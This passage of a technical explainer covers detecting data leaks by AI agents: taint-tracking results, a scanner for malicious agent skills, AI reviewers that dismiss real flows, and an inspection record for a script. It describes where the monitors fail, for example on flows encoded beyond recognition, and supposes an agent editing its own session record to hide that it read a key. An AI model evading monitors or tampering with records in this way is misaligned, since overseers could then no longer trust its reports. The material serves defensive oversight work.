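| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 |

The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because FIDES treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow, while TaintBench counts an alarm as false if the content didn't influence the action. FIDES's approach is reasonable for a system meant to block leaks before they happen.

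In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, the similarity in meaning had become too weak, mostly after repeated paraphrasing. In the other three, the source affected which action the agent took but left little trace in the text. Most false alarms came from outputs that shared the source's topic or that the model could have produced from general knowledge.

These tests can't prove that a secret didn't leak. The third test requires a similarity of at least 0.60, so a flow that scores 0.59 can go undetected. If an agent turned the dashboard key into a large integer, the result would share neither wording nor meaning with the original. The fifth question might still catch it, but the answer is a model's prediction, and its stated confidence is not a measured probability. Even a correct answer would apply only to the recorded run.

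The detection rate also depends on the model running the agent. It fell from 93.5% to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini. Part of the drop is probably because the stronger model ignored the planted text, so there was no flow to find. These cases can't be separated from real misses in the 54.7% figure, because TaintBench's labels record what each scenario was designed to do, not what happened.

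NeuroTaint would record a run of report.py as one tool call, so it couldn't detect line 11 writing to the log. It would be more useful after line 12 prints the customer rows. If the agent later put Ana Ruiz's details in a test file or reworded them in a message, NeuroTaint might connect them to the printed rows.

### When part of the program is in English

Zhao and colleagues' scanner for agent skills gives the model a narrower job. The model translates a skill's instructions into program statements, and fixed rules then make most of the decisions. The scanner labels each value with how far to trust it, how sensitive it is and which operations produced it. One rule raises an alarm if sensitive data goes into an outgoing network request. A model still judges whether a passage tells the agent to ignore its safety rules or only quotes such an instruction.

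Zhao and colleagues checked the translation on 400 instruction steps, each from a different skill. Depending on the model, it was fully correct for 92.5% to 94.5% of them. If the rate is 94% and errors are independent, the chance of translating all of a ten-step skill correctly is

```
0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54
```

Many of the errors may not affect the verdict, though an omitted upload could.

The scanner caught 95.2% of the malicious skills in its balanced test but wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. Its detection rate ranged from 89.7% to 98.3% across five language models. A competing scanner, A.I.G, had slightly better precision, but its detection rate ranged from 61.5% to 94.0%. The first scanner may have been more consistent because it leaves less of the decision to the model.

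The results were different in a real marketplace of 66,157 skills. The scanner flagged 2,473, and people confirmed 627 of these as malicious after reading the evidence and running the skills. Two publishers produced 88% of the confirmed cases. If the other 1,846 flagged skills were harmless, the false-alarm rate was under 3%. The harmless skills in the balanced test included some of the most-installed ones, which may do more things that look risky. Nobody reviewed the 63,684 skills that the scanner didn't flag, so the number of missed malicious skills is unknown.

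A skill that triggers no alarm could still leak data. The scanner has rules for 191 Python functions, 91 JavaScript functions and 59 shell commands, and it may miss a leak through anything else. It also relies partly on a file's name to judge how sensitive its contents are. It recognizes well-known password locations but may miss customer records in a file called `data2.csv`.

### AI reviewers of reported flows

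An AI reviewer can also examine the flows that a tool reports. Cai and colleagues gave four language models the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged and asked whether each flow should be blocked as unsafe. Their published rates imply these counts:

| Reviewer | Real flows dismissed, of 187 | False alarms accepted, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 1 |
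| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 0 |

All four reviewers removed nearly every false alarm, but they also dismissed real flows. With the best reviewer, the total number of missed flows rose from 13 to 21. Some dismissals may be defensible, since a reviewer could recognize a flow and still consider it harmless. Newer models may do better. Even so, a team that wants to miss as few leaks as possible should let an AI reviewer sort the alerts but not delete them.

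Adding another AI reviewer helps only if it catches leaks that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the leaks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then

```
share of leaks that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)
```

If two reviewers each miss 10% of leaks, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and 10% when they always miss the same leaks. Two copies of one model are more likely to miss the same leaks than two different models are, because the copies have the same training. In the CodeQL rewriting study, one model usually made the same changes each time it refactored a function. A team can estimate ρ by planting known leaks in test programs and counting how often both reviewers miss the same one.

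Santra and colleagues tried using a second copy of a model as a critic, which challenged each answer that a capability was absent and had to cite the code. They tested this with two models, giving two of the twelve arrangements of models working alone. Even when the best of the twelve was picked for each agent, the average result was worse than that of static analysis. They did not report how often the two copies agreed.

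An AI verifier's agreement can also be misleading. When Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on 43 real agents, a separate AI verifier accepted 99.4% of the high-severity candidates and 98.4% of the medium ones. They note that these rates reflect only the verifier's judgment. The evidence for the most serious findings is stronger, because people confirmed that all 123 critical paths were in the code. They also built working attacks for ten of the critical and high-severity findings.

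### What people add

People supplied the correct answers in several of these tests, so the scores don't show how often people are wrong. Zhao and colleagues did measure how well two people agreed when they labelled the 400 instruction steps. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the question. The two people had written guidelines to follow and looked at one step at a time, so an engineer reading a long code change at the end of the day may be less reliable.

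At ten minutes per skill, a reviewer would need about 412 hours, or ten working weeks, to read the 2,473 flagged skills, and more than five years to read all 66,157. The scanner makes the review possible, but about three out of four flagged skills would not be confirmed as malicious. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to approve skills without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

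Permission prompts can cause the same problem, and they often omit the information a person needs to make a good decision. A request to run `python report.py` looks the same whether line 11 logs the key or only the words "post failed". It would be better to ask a person only when the inspection's findings change, such as when customer data would go to a new destination. The prompt could then name the data and its recipient.

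A flow path also gives the reviewer less to read. The path for the leak to the log is only three lines of report.py, so the reviewer can check each step and then compare the result with the policy. A path would save much more reading in a program of 10,000 lines. Cai and colleagues didn't compare their AI reviewers with others who read the whole record, so we can't tell from their test how much the path itself helped.

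A data-flow path can only start from a listed source, so someone who knows the data should check the lists of sources and sinks against the whole script at least once.

### An inspection record for report.py

An inspection record should state the evidence for each conclusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. An AI reviewer's comment that the log looks safe may influence the person who approves the script, but the evidence supporting the approval is a taint result or a test.

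The record below is an invented example for a repaired report.py. Line 11 now logs only "post failed", line 12 is gone, and the script runs under the supervisor that hides its errors and running time from the agent. The agent made the repair in a new session.

| Entry | Finding | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The key and the count may go to the dashboard; nothing else from the key or the records may leave | The employee responsible for customer data |
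| Sources | The key on line 3 and the customer file on line 4 | A person who read the script; an AI reviewer found no others |
| Sinks | The dashboard on line 9, the log on line 11 and Python's error messages | The same person, and a test copy in which the taint tool caught a planted leak to each sink |
| Paths found | The key and the count reach the dashboard; no path reaches the log | The taint tool, for explicit flows only |
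| Unresolved calls | `requests.post` may follow a redirect to another address | An AI reviewer raised it, and a person confirmed it in the library's documentation |
| Release points | The count, on line 7 | The written release entry, and a test with two customer files |
| Remaining channels | "Post failed" reveals that the request failed; the time of the request hints at the size of the file | The responsible employee, who accepted both |
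| What the agent had read | The column names, but no customer rows and no key | The session record, which the agent can't edit |

An AI reviewer can catch the redirect risk, which a taint rule that checks only the address on line 9 would miss. By default, the `requests` library follows a redirect from the dashboard to another site. It removes the authorization header when the host changes, but some redirects make it send the body again, so the count could reach an address that nobody approved. The company could decide to trust the dashboard's redirects or have the agent add `allow_redirects=False` to the call.

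The last row depends on an accurate session record. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that they rarely reported records protected against tampering. If the agent could edit its own record, it could remove the step in which it read the key, so software outside the agent's control should write the record.

### Changes that require a new inspection

Some changes affect only part of the record:

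| Change | What to inspect again |
|---|---|
| Any edit to report.py | Paths, calls and the release test; a person reads the changed lines |
| A new version of Python or a library | Library summaries, paths and tests |
| A new dashboard address | The policy and the release |
| A new reader of the log, such as an outside firm | The policy, the log's label and the remaining channels |
| A second count from the same records | Both releases together |
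| A repair written after the agent has read customer rows | The new program text, for copied data or planted requests |

A summary can become wrong even if nobody edits the function it describes. For example, adding one implementation of an interface can make the interface's summary false. This is one reason Kishor and colleagues repeat their check after every change. In their tests, the check took between 2 and 141 seconds for each codebase. The model took 4 to 12 minutes to write the summaries, but it had to write them only once.

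A new version of the taint tool or the AI reviewer may find a problem that the old version missed, so the team should run it on scripts that have already passed. To detect other changes, the team can store cryptographic hashes of the script and its settings with the record, along with the library versions. Before each nightly run, the supervisor can check the current files and library versions against the record and refuse to start report.py if anything differs.
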